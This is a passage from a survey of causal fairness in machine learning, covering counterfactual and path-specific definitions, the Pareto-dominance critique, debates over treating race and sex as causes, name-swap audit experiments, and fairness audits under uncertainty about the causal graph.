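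Edström and colleagues also proved when both constraints can hold exactly. If x is the protected attribute and w an allowed feature, and both influence the outcome directly, a predictor can ignore x and keep the true effect of w only if

∂²E[Y | causes of Y] / ∂w∂x = 0

This means the effect of w must be the same at every value of x. If a prior offence raises the risk of reoffending by 5 points at age 20 but 2 points at age 50, no predictor that ignores age can get both right.

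On the COMPAS data, they forbade direct effects of race, sex and age but allowed effects through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

| Network | Accuracy | Forbidden effects | Change in allowed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Forbidden effects penalised | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalised | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The two adjusted networks differ by more than the margin of error in allowed effects, but not in accuracy. Derivatives measure effects less well for attributes with two values. When Edström and colleagues instead switched each person's recorded race, the effect was 0.29 in the original network and 0.08 in the network with both penalties, but 0.08 was still four times what the derivative suggested. Like Nabi and Shpitser, they treated prior offences as legitimate evidence, although unequal policing may have influenced that evidence.

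*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2025), also by Plečko and Bareinboim, compares the removal of different effects by dividing the reduction in discrimination along a path by the resulting increase in prediction loss. If removing a direct effect of 0.10 adds 0.01 to the loss, the ratio is 10. If removing an indirect effect of 0.06 adds 0.03, the ratio is 2, so a lender that could remove only one effect would reduce discrimination more per unit of added loss by removing the direct one. This comparison assumes that the same amount of discrimination is equally bad on every path.

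### What a decision does to people

All these definitions concern the effect of group on a prediction or decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from a second family, which concerns the effect of a decision on people. The distinction matters whenever the decision can change the outcome. If detaining a defendant prevents a crime, the records will show that the defendant committed no crime, and the judge's decision will look like a mistake.

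Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 400 would commit a crime if released. A risk tool flags 70% of them and 20% of everyone else. In group 1, judges detain half of the 400, regardless of the tool's flags, preventing 200 crimes. In group 0, they detain nobody. Of the 600 people in group 0 who commit no new crime, the tool has flagged 120, or 20%. Of the 800 in group 1, who include the 200 detained, it has flagged 120 + 140 = 260, or 32.5%. The tool treats both groups identically, but this difference makes it seem biased against group 1. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, but it never passed.

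Definitions in the second family avoid this by comparing potential outcomes. Let D be 1 if the judge detains the defendant. Let Y(0) indicate whether the defendant would commit a crime if released, and Y(1) whether they would if detained, for example after a short time in jail.

- Counterfactual equalized odds, D ⊥ A | Y(0): among people who would commit a crime if released, judges detain the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would not.
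- Counterfactual predictive parity, Y(0) ⊥ A | D = 1: among detained people, the share who would have committed a crime if released is the same in each group.
- Principal fairness, D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1): among people with the same pair of potential outcomes, such as those who would commit a crime only if released, judges detain the same share of each group.

Imai and Jiang proposed the last of these in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Unlike the other two, it depends on whether detaining someone would prevent a crime. In the next example, judges detain some of the people who would commit a crime if released, and nobody else.

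| Detained | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a crime only if released | 180 of 300 | 20 of 100 |
| Would commit a crime either way | 20 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
| Both | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |

The bottom row satisfies counterfactual equalized odds but violates principal fairness. Detention prevents crimes by most of the people detained in group 0, while most of those detained in group 1 lose their freedom without making anyone safer.

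Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same defendant, so these rates have to come from an experiment or from assumptions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to use experimental data on a pretrial risk score. For each type of defendant, it measures the largest difference between racial groups in judges' decisions, both when judges see the score and when they don't. If the score makes judges fairer, the difference should be smaller when they see it.

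### Policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues then asked what happens to a college that adopts one of these causal definitions. Its admissions committee values both graduation and diversity, and the value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0)

Members of the committee may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it is not negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy that fits the same number of places is better for every nonnegative λ, in which case every member would reject the dominated policy.

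They proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) is strongly Pareto dominated. The main conditions are:

- Everyone on the committee agrees on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all.
- The value of applicants varies continuously, so that no large block of them has exactly the same value.
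- Each group includes some applicants worth admitting.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here, as when we say a dart will almost never hit the exact centre of a board. The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds. An efficient college admits the best applicants in each group, so with two groups it has two cut-offs to choose. Once it chooses one, the number of places fixes the other. But the definition requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among people who would graduate and among people who would not. One free cut-off can satisfy both conditions only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break the match. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that ordinary equalized odds has the same problem.

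Counterfactual predictive parity imposes only one condition here, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. But no efficient policy can do so in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

To measure how much worse the fair policies are, which the theorem does not establish, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, to a college that admits half. Members of the target group have fewer educational opportunities, which lowers their preparation and test scores. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score. With λ = ¼, admitting someone from the target group is worth as much as a 25-point increase in an applicant's chance of graduating. The best policy under each of the five definitions was strongly dominated.

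Counterfactual fairness did worst because it forced the college to hold a lottery. If an applicant has the highest chance of admission, say 80%, the definition requires that to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. None of their chances is above 80%, so all of them must be exactly 80%. If any test score is possible for the counterfactual applicant, everyone in the other group has an 80% chance, and by the same argument so does everyone in the first group. Everyone must therefore have the same chance, which is 50% if the college has places for half the applicants. If the college also considered age, which race does not influence, it could choose by age but still not by test score.

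The simulation's equations give a rough estimate of how many graduates the college would lose by using a lottery. If admitted, about 68% of the other group and 50% of the target group would graduate, so a lottery would produce about 31,000 graduates from 50,000 places. Admitting the half of each group with the highest test scores would admit as many people from the target group as the lottery and produce about 38,000 graduates. The college could then give 2,000 more places to the target group and still have well over 6,000 more graduates than with the lottery.

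The need for a lottery depends on how race affects test scores. If it lowers the score of everyone in a group by the same 10 points, as in the equation X = U − 10A, the college can be counterfactually fair by using a cut-off 10 points lower for that group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect would be rare. The result also covers only policies based on the applicant's record. A college could avoid the lottery by using the background factors directly, but no college can observe them.

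### Whose preferences count

A defender of these definitions can accept the theorem but deny that it matters. A rule against wrongful treatment does not have to produce the results that decision-makers prefer. If all of a shop's owners and customers prefer white staff, fair hiring gives every one of them a result they like less, but the shop still owes it to its applicants. The test for disparate treatment that Plečko and Bareinboim quote likewise depends on how a similar person outside the protected group would have fared, not on whether the employer or society gained from the decision.

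The theorem's utilities add up a separate value for each person admitted, so they cannot express the belief that it is wrong to treat applicants differently because of race, whatever the total. Someone with that belief might prefer the constrained policy, in which case not everyone would reject it. The alternatives may also be illegal, because efficient policies generally use a different cut-off for each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

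Even someone who cares only about results can question the choice of utility. In the simulation, a student with a 50% chance of graduating if admitted would have a 38% chance if rejected, because other colleges exist. For a student with a 95% chance if admitted, the chance after a rejection would be 92%. Admission therefore raises the weaker student's chance by 12 percentage points and the stronger student's by 3, but the college's utility is higher for admitting the stronger student. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) instead compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. In the same admissions example, many efficient policies satisfy this criterion.

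The defence is more convincing for some definitions than for others. Forbidding a direct effect of race protects applicants from an identifiable wrong, which may justify having a few fewer graduates. It is harder to say whom a lottery protects. Applicants from the target group who prepared well despite attending poor schools lose their advantage over everyone else, and the lottery does not improve those schools.

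The defence is also weaker when the people a decision affects want the same thing as the decision-maker. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of diabetes screening. There are enough tests for everyone, and each patient wants one only if their risk justifies the inconvenience. If the disease is more common in one group, equal screening rates would mean testing some people who would rather not be tested, or leaving out some who would benefit.

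## 2019 onward: what would it mean to change someone's race or sex?

Most causal definitions of fairness compare a person with the same person in another group. Nobody can make that comparison for race or sex, and some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars doubt that it has a clear meaning. If they are right, an arrow from race to income in a causal graph may be an error that better data cannot fix.

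### No causation without manipulation

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin are known for the slogan "No causation without manipulation". In their framework, a cause is a treatment that a person could receive or not receive, such as a drug, and its effect is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in this sense, because someone whose race changed would no longer be the same person. On this view, the statement that race affects income can only mean that the two are associated.

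*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) explains a second difficulty, which is timing. If a person's race is set at birth, nearly everything an analyst might hold constant, such as schooling or work history, comes later and may be an effect of race. If it is, holding it constant removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

Two epidemiologists, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, suggested a narrower reading in 2014. Suppose a study finds that Black people are less healthy than white people even after adjusting for family and neighbourhood wealth. The remaining gap can be read as the inequality that would persist if both groups had the same family and neighbourhood circumstances. Similarly, in the causal model from the first section, giving group 1 the incomes of group 0 would cut the gap in loan approvals from 40 points to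 20. An analyst can report the remaining 20 points without saying what it would mean to change an applicant's group.

### Is department choice an effect of sex?

Kohler-Hausmann, who works in law and sociology, agrees that being unable to run an experiment is only a practical problem. Her objection is about what race is. She starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories came from historical practices such as slavery, immigration law and segregated housing, not from biology. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) used this view to argue against causal graphs that include race or sex. Their argument can be set out in five steps.

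1. A causal graph treats its arrows as separate mechanisms, so that an analyst can change one and leave the others as they were. This property is called modularity.
2. Being a woman, or being Black, consists partly of social facts, such as which careers other people consider suitable for members of the group.
3. Causal graphs draw many of these facts as effects of sex or race.
4. But a fact that helps to make a category what it is cannot also be a separate effect of that category, because changing the fact changes the category.
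5. Such graphs are therefore not modular, and the direct and indirect effects calculated from them have no clear meaning.

The fourth step depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give Catholicism as a social example. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics gave up Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. An analyst who tried to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from all these things would have little left to measure.

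In the Berkeley admissions graph, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, professors might stop seeing a female applicant as unusual, which would change the direct effect of sex on admission. Dividing the admissions gap at machismatics and social warfare into direct and indirect parts assumes that the direct effect would stay the same.

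This is a serious problem for the indirect effect, which requires us to imagine that all the women choose departments as men do, but it is less serious for the direct effect. If one woman writes "male" on her form, the rest of society stays as it is, and the professors' reaction to the form is a fact about the present world. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are possible for individuals but think a causal graph is supposed to describe how the categories work in general.

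They also argue that the direct effect alone can't show why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The graph would then have an arrow from earlobes to admission, just like the arrow from sex to admission. The rejections would be irrational and unkind, but nobody would pass a civil rights law to prevent them. Sex is different because it is tied to schooling, careers and expectations, which the graph places on separate, indirect paths.

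A defender of causal definitions can accept this last point. A graph does not show why an arrow matters morally, and path-specific definitions already require someone to make that judgement. The larger argument depends on which facts constitute a category, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not give a rule for deciding. Some constructivists think race consists only of appearance and ancestry, to which society has attached importance. On that view, an applicant's neighbourhood is an ordinary effect of race, and the arrow from race to neighbourhood can stay in the graph. Others count housing, employment and social position as parts of race, which leaves much less for race to cause.

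The argument also applies, in part, to VanderWeele and Robinson's proposal. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the link between race and health would stay the same if Black and white people had equally wealthy families and neighbourhoods, because race might then mean something different. The 20 points left in the lending model might also shrink or disappear.

### Which other person?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) make a similar criticism of counterfactual fairness. They ask how anyone could judge the statement that Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina. The answer depends first on what race is. If race is a biological trait, we can at least imagine it being different. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that one person's race could change while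 the history stayed the same. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological theory, which they regard as scientifically outdated.

Second, someone has to choose which alternative Nora to consider. She might have grown up in the same house with the same savings, or in the richer neighbourhood where a white family like hers would probably have lived. The first Nora might be rejected and the second admitted. Kasirzadeh and Smart found no neutral way to decide which is closer to the real Nora. They want developers to state what they think race is, whom they consulted and what they chose to keep fixed.

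Counterfactual fairness changes a person's race and everything that depends on it, and keeps only the background factors the same. Some critics inaccurately describe it as keeping everything except race the same, but they also ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race, and that question does apply. In the law school study, Kusner and colleagues kept each student's "knowledge" the same when they changed the student's race. Anyone who thinks that segregated schools affect what students know will want a counterfactual in which knowledge can change too.

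### Race as shorthand for many changes

Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the ordinary way of speaking in a 2014 commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Like other critics of Holland's rule, they thought an imagined intervention can define an effect even if nobody could perform it. Judea Pearl made a similar case in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, which calls the rule a dogma that has stopped some researchers from describing race or sex as causes. Similarly, researchers may not force people to smoke, but they can still learn what smoking does by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. This argument answers Holland but not Kohler-Hausmann, who never required the experiment to be practical.

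Kusner and colleagues' reply in *Counterfactual Fairness* comes closer. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific ones, which might include changing a person's name, school and neighbourhood. Each might be possible alone, although nobody could carry out all of them together. They think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, since people can call a result unfair only if some plausible chain of causes connects it to race.

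The shorthand is useful only if everyone knows what it stands for. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, showed how to make that explicit. Their example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. Crimson is one way of being red, not an effect of red, so a single causal graph should not contain both. They put shades such as crimson and cyan in a detailed model and the colours red and blue in a simpler one, then specify which shades count as which colour. In the same way, appearance, ancestry, name and employment belong in a detailed model, and race belongs in a simpler one.

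The two models must also give the same effects, a condition called causal consistency. Repainting an object from crimson to cyan, or from scarlet to turquoise, must affect the bird in the same way as changing "red" to "blue" in the simpler model. If this holds, the colour causes the pecking even though nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so the fourth step of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not undermine the causal claim.

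Whether race meets the condition is partly an empirical question. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group. It would approve 57% of them if they had names typical of another group, and 50% if they also had addresses typical of that group. If both changes count as a change of race, the effect of race is 3 points when only names change and 10 when addresses change too. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, in which nearly all the ways of changing race have effects close to the average. Here the average is 6.5 points and neither effect is close to it, so "the effect of race" would need a more exact description. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing which comparisons to make requires a moral judgement.

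In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) imagine a world in which protected attributes have no causal effects and train models on data adjusted to resemble it. For the COMPAS data, this means estimating, for example, how many prior offences a defendant would have had if ethnicity had not influenced that number. This approach doesn't require imagining the defendant with another ethnicity, but it needs equally strong assumptions. A constructivist might add that races would hardly exist in a world where race had no effects.

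### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race instead of the effect of race itself. The treatment occurs when an employer or police officer perceives someone's race. This removes both of the older difficulties, because researchers can change that perception, for instance by altering a file, and can treat everything that happened to the person earlier as fixed.

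The proposal also resembles how US courts describe discrimination. In a 2020 decision on Title VII, the Supreme Court wrote that its test "directs us to change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. But Greiner and Rubin acknowledged that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

An analyst also has to decide when the perception happens. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which an expert for the Justice Department used 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. In 2015 the judge found the comparison inadequate, partly because it did not account for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. But a deputy judges a driver's behaviour after seeing the driver, so ethnicity may already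 have influenced that judgement. Adjusting for the judgement could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

Requiring an identical counterpart can also make a discrimination claim almost impossible to prove. In 18 New York cases, the Drug Enforcement Administration lured people into planning robberies of drug dealers. None of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused to order the government to release more information, partly because the defendants could not identify a white person whom agents had ignored after an informant described them as a possible robber. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, objects that nobody had first said which differences between groups could fairly explain the result.

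Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what a perception of race includes. If a prosecutor sees that an arrested man is Black and therefore assumes that he is poor and has been in trouble before, those assumptions are part of the perception. A researcher who holds them constant will underestimate the effect of perceived race. There may be a good reason to hold them constant, such as that prosecutors should be allowed to consider a real criminal record. But that is a view about fair treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend it openly instead of presenting it as a statistical adjustment.

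### The same résumé under another name

Field experiments show what this approach can measure. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They assigned white-sounding and Black-sounding names at random, so résumé quality was the same for both groups. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5.

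| Responses from employers | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.5% | 10.8% |
| Black-sounding names | 6.2% | 6.7% |

Because the names were assigned at random, other differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap. But employers may have reacted to more than race, since a name can also suggest social class. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow pointed out that a researcher controls the signal an employer receives but not what the employer perceives.

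The table is also relevant to Kohler-Hausmann's claim that the same credential can mean different things depending on the applicant's race. For instance, an employer who knows that a city's schools are segregated may value a high school diploma differently for Black and white applicants. In the experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white-sounding names and 0.5 for Black-sounding ones. That fits the claim, but each rate comes from only about 1,200 résumés, so the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

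Kohler-Hausmann thinks experiments that vary applicants' names do reveal discrimination. In her view, they do so because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because the name isolates race from everything connected with it.

Language models make the test much easier to run, since a researcher can submit the same application repeatedly under different names. The two 2025 studies described earlier found gaps in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks's models favoured Black job candidates, while Nguyen and Tan's Gemma 2B favoured white university applicants. The models and tasks differed, so these results do not contradict each other, but they show that a result for one model and task is weak evidence about another.

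Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer race from the colleges on a résumé. This makes it harder to say what a fair test should change. If a researcher replaces "Jamal" with "Greg" but leaves Howard University, a historically Black university, the résumé still suggests that the applicant is Black. Replacing the university too would give the two applicants different educations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies this kind of difficulty, because the university is both a qualification and part of what the résumé conveys about race.

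### What a name leaves out

Swapping the name on an application measures how a decision-maker responds to a signal of race or sex when the rest of the application stays the same. Any earlier disadvantage that shaped the application is present in both copies, so the comparison doesn't measure it.

Suppose 60% of applicants from group 0 have a training certificate but only 30% from group 1 do, because the local college refused to admit group 1 for years. An employer ignores names and interviews half of the applicants who have the certificate and a tenth of the others. Swapping names therefore has no measured effect, yet the employer interviews 34% of group 0 and 22% of group 1. Counterfactual fairness would count the influence of the college's policy as unfair, but swapping names does not detect it.

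The two tests can also give opposite results. The college that added ten points to group 1's test scores, to make up for worse schooling, was counterfactually fair. But an auditor who swapped names on its applications would report discrimination against group 0, because the same score would count for more with a group 1 name.

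## 2017 to 2026: fairness judgements when the causal graph is uncertain

Analysts who accept that race and sex can be causes still have to know what these affect, and how. Every causal definition of fairness starts from a causal graph, but analysts rarely know the right one. They draw it from partial knowledge or use a program to infer it from the records they are auditing.

### Why records rarely settle the graph

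Researchers call this kind of inference causal discovery. Most discovery programs check which variables are independent of each other. Suppose A and C are related in general, but not among people with the same B. Three graphs explain this: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and a program can't choose between them without further assumptions. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops.

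Common sense rules out some candidate graphs, since nobody's job determines their race, but the remaining graphs can still lead to different judgements about fairness. Suppose group, neighbourhood and income are all related, and a bank may consider income but not neighbourhood. The same records can fit two different graphs. In one, neighbourhoods affect income through their schools, so part of the income gap between groups comes from segregation. In the other, income decides where people live, so segregation causes none of the gap.

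Hidden common causes and selection into the data make this worse. Suppose half of each group comes from wealthy families, and a lender approves applicants at these rates:

| | Wealthy family | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 40% |
| Group 1 | 70% | 30% |

Suppose a lender accepts applications only from people with jobs. Employers hire everyone in group 0, but in group 1 they hire only people from wealthy families. The lender's records omit family wealth and show approval rates of 60% for group 0 and 70% for group 1. An auditor whose causal graph has only one arrow, from group to approval, concludes that the lender favours group 1 by 10 points. An auditor who adds family wealth and hiring to the graph reaches the opposite conclusion, because the lender penalises group 1 by 10 points at each level of wealth. If the lender acted on the first conclusion and cut group 1's approval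 rate to 60%, it would double the real penalty to 20 points.

Even a correct causal graph does not determine the model's equations. Silva pointed out that no experiment can show how the scores one person would have in two different groups are related.

### Who is missing from the data

Most causal fairness models assume that background factors are independent of group. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that, for the law school data, this implies that the men who applied would all still have finished college and taken the LSAT if they had been born female. As a group, they would also have earned the same grades as the women who did apply. Randomisation justifies such an assumption in a medical trial, but the applicants' sex was not randomly assigned, and some of the men might never have applied had they been born female.

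Fawkes and colleagues turned this into a test. They assumed that sex at birth is as good as random in the whole population. A model with independent background factors can then be right only if, for women with any features x,

P(in the data if born male | x) = P(in the data | x) × (men's rate of entering the data / women's rate)

The Adult census dataset includes everyone in the underlying census records who met fixed rules, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met them was certain to be included. Women enter the data at 0.475 times the rate of men, so each woman would need to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, times as likely to be included had she been born male. For a woman who was already certain to be included, that would mean a probability of about 210%, which is impossible.

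This undermines the experiments on the Adult dataset by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa and Gillam, whose path-specific calculations rely on background factors being independent. Passing the test would not have proved their models right. A full census or a random sample would avoid the problem, but most fairness datasets cover only people who applied, borrowed or were arrested.

One possible reply is that the counterfactual changes a person's sex only at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues answer that grades and test scores should then stay the same, because they came earlier. The comparison in that case amounts to changing the name on the form.

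### One predictor for several models

In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues, who had also defined counterfactual fairness, looked for predictors that are fair under several causal models at once. Exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose one expert thinks worse schooling lowers group 1's test scores by ten points and another thinks it lowers them by twenty. A group 1 applicant with 60 points would have scored 70 in group 0 by the first expert's estimate and 80 by the second's. To be fair under both models, a college must give the same prediction to group 0 applicants with 70 and 80 points, and by the same argument to those with 80 and 90. If other experts propose every estimate between ten and twenty, everyone must get the same prediction.

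Russell and colleagues therefore allowed a small difference ε:

|f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| ≤ ε

where x′ is what the person's features would have been in group a′, according to a given model. With ε = 0.05, the college's prediction can rise by up to 0.1 for every ten points. If a model gives only probabilities for x′, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The method has four steps.

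1. Fit each candidate causal model to the data.
2. Use each model to calculate every person's features in the other group.
3. Train a predictor to minimise its error plus λ times a penalty, which adds up, over all people and models, any difference beyond ε.
4. Choose the smallest λ that meets the condition.

They tested this on the law school data with the two models from the original study, and on the COMPAS data with two graphs that differed in some arrows. They required the condition to hold for 95% of people under both models. On the COMPAS data, the predictors clearly outperformed a constant prediction even at strict settings. As ε grew, their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained model.

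A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a list of candidate models, and that the real difficulty is finding that list. Russell and colleagues mostly took the list for granted, but the method protects people only if at least one model on it is close to the truth.

### Bounds and worst cases

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) kept the arrows in the causal graph fixed and examined how much hidden common causes could distort judgements of counterfactual fairness.

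1. Fit a model without hidden causes, and train a fair predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit a second model in which hidden factors make the residuals of different features correlate, up to a limit p.
3. Use the second model to calculate each person's features in the other group, and see how the prediction changes.
4. Search for the correlations that make the average squared change largest, then repeat with other values of p.

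Experts can then judge whether hidden causes could plausibly be strong enough to make the predictor unacceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues applied this method to the law school data and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation. Race was the protected attribute. In both cases, the worst-case unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors at every value of p.

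That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured the distance from the fair predictor's output, not the change when a person's race changed. The hidden factors also linked features only to one another, not to race, so the test doesn't cover the selection problem. In a purely linear model, such factors don't bias the counterfactual, because it depends only on the total effect of race. A regression may misjudge how much of race's effect on LSAT scores runs through grades, but it still gets the total right.

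Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated ranges for fairness measures instead of single values. If Q is a measure of unfairness and M is the set of causal models that fit the records and the analyst's assumptions,

smallest Q in M ≤ true Q ≤ largest Q in M

The analyst draws a graph of how the records differ from reality and sets a limit on the difference, such as a maximum share of wrong labels. A program then searches for the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could take within that limit. Raising the limit shows when this range becomes too wide to be useful.

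For the lender in the first section, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Suppose up to 5% of its 2,000 repayment labels are wrong. If the 80 refused repayers in group 1 were really non-repayers, and 20 refused non-repayers in group 0 were really repayers, the true positive rates would actually be 77% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. A different set of errors could put group 0 ahead by 16 points. The 12-point gap in approval rates would stay the same because it does not depend on the labels.

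Fawkes and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 standard datasets, where demographic parity was least sensitive to faulty data and predictive parity was most sensitive. They also checked the datasets for labels that stand in for the real outcome, selection, and policies that influence the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. For a predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough to raise the upper bound on its violation of equalized odds to the maximum.

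These bounds describe the worst case, which may be far from the truth. Further assumptions narrow them. In the COMPAS data, for example, an analyst could assume that every recorded offence is real and that, within each race, offenders escape detection at random. The analyst could then calculate the false negative rate exactly, but the result would be wrong if the assumptions were false.

### Averaging over possible graphs

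Valério and colleagues generate the causal graphs with a discovery algorithm. They resample the data many times, run the algorithm on each sample, and list every graph in the resulting equivalence class. They then fit equations to each graph, calculate what each person's features would be if that person belonged to the other group, and count how many of a classifier's predictions switch.

One simulation had a group variable A, two features and a logistic regression that used only the features. The table gives the share of rejected people whom the classifier would accept if their group changed from 0 to 1.

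| Analyst's assumption | Average | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A comes before both features | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| A does not influence the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The second and third rows both give fairly narrow ranges, but opposite verdicts.

With the COMPAS data, the researchers first put no restrictions on the causal graphs, which allowed prior convictions to be a cause of race. They then required race, age and sex to come before the other variables. Under the remaining graphs, changing a defendant's race from white to Black turned 26.5% of one classifier's predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1%. For another classifier, the figure was 28.8% under every graph. The effect is less certain than these ranges suggest, because they cover only disagreement among graphs from a single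 algorithm. That algorithm assumes no hidden causes, and the researchers used linear equations.

Russell and colleagues had argued against averaging for a different reason: a prediction can look fair on average and still be very unfair under one of the models. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) instead trains the predictor for the worst case. In its hiring example, a physically demanding job justifies using strength tests, but gender and nationality should not otherwise affect the prediction. Chikahara groups related variables into clusters, because a graph of a few clusters requires far fewer independence tests than a graph of every variable. Where the direction of an arrow is unclear, the method lists the possible sets of variables to adjust for and penalises the predictor for the greatest unfairness found under any of them. The method assumes that no hidden factor influences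 two features.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs from four causal discovery algorithms with an expert's graph for 299 heart failure patients. The algorithms found between 6 and 10 of the expert's 27 links, though the expert's graph contained loops, which these algorithms cannot reproduce. The estimated direct effect of sex on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with one of the discovered graphs, and the indirect effect also changed sign. However, the estimates based on the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 points, so the reversals are weak evidence about heart failure.

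Errors in an expert's graph matter too. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that lenders publish a graph before using a model, so that they cannot later choose one that makes the model look fair. In simulated loan data with direct discrimination by gender, changing gender along forbidden paths altered 43.0% of decisions. When the graph left out the arrow from gender to the outcome, the measured share was 1.2%. Publishing the graph in advance would not stop a lender from leaving out that arrow.

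### Three procedures, one income dataset

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three causal discovery procedures on the same features of the Adult data and looked for paths of arrows from protected attributes to income. PC builds a graph from independence tests, GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score, and FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes.

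| Procedure | Paths to income |
|---|---|
| PC | Sex directly, and through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | Sex directly; none from race |
| FCI | Marital status only; race, sex and age unresolved |

An auditor with only the GES graph might report that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues want the auditor to report instead that GES found no path from race to income, since the data omit inherited wealth, discrimination by employers and unequal access to schools. The graphs disagree only mildly, because PC and GES both found a direct path from sex to income, and FCI left open whether there was one. The researchers do not treat the three graphs as equally credible. Even if all three had agreed, the result would not have been conclusive, because of how people were selected for the Adult data.

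A proposed document called a Causal Card would accompany each fairness finding. It would record the claim and the decision it concerns, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds when these are reasonably changed. It would also label the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and state what the institution did in response. The card for the Adult example states that no single graph justifies a categorical claim about discrimination.

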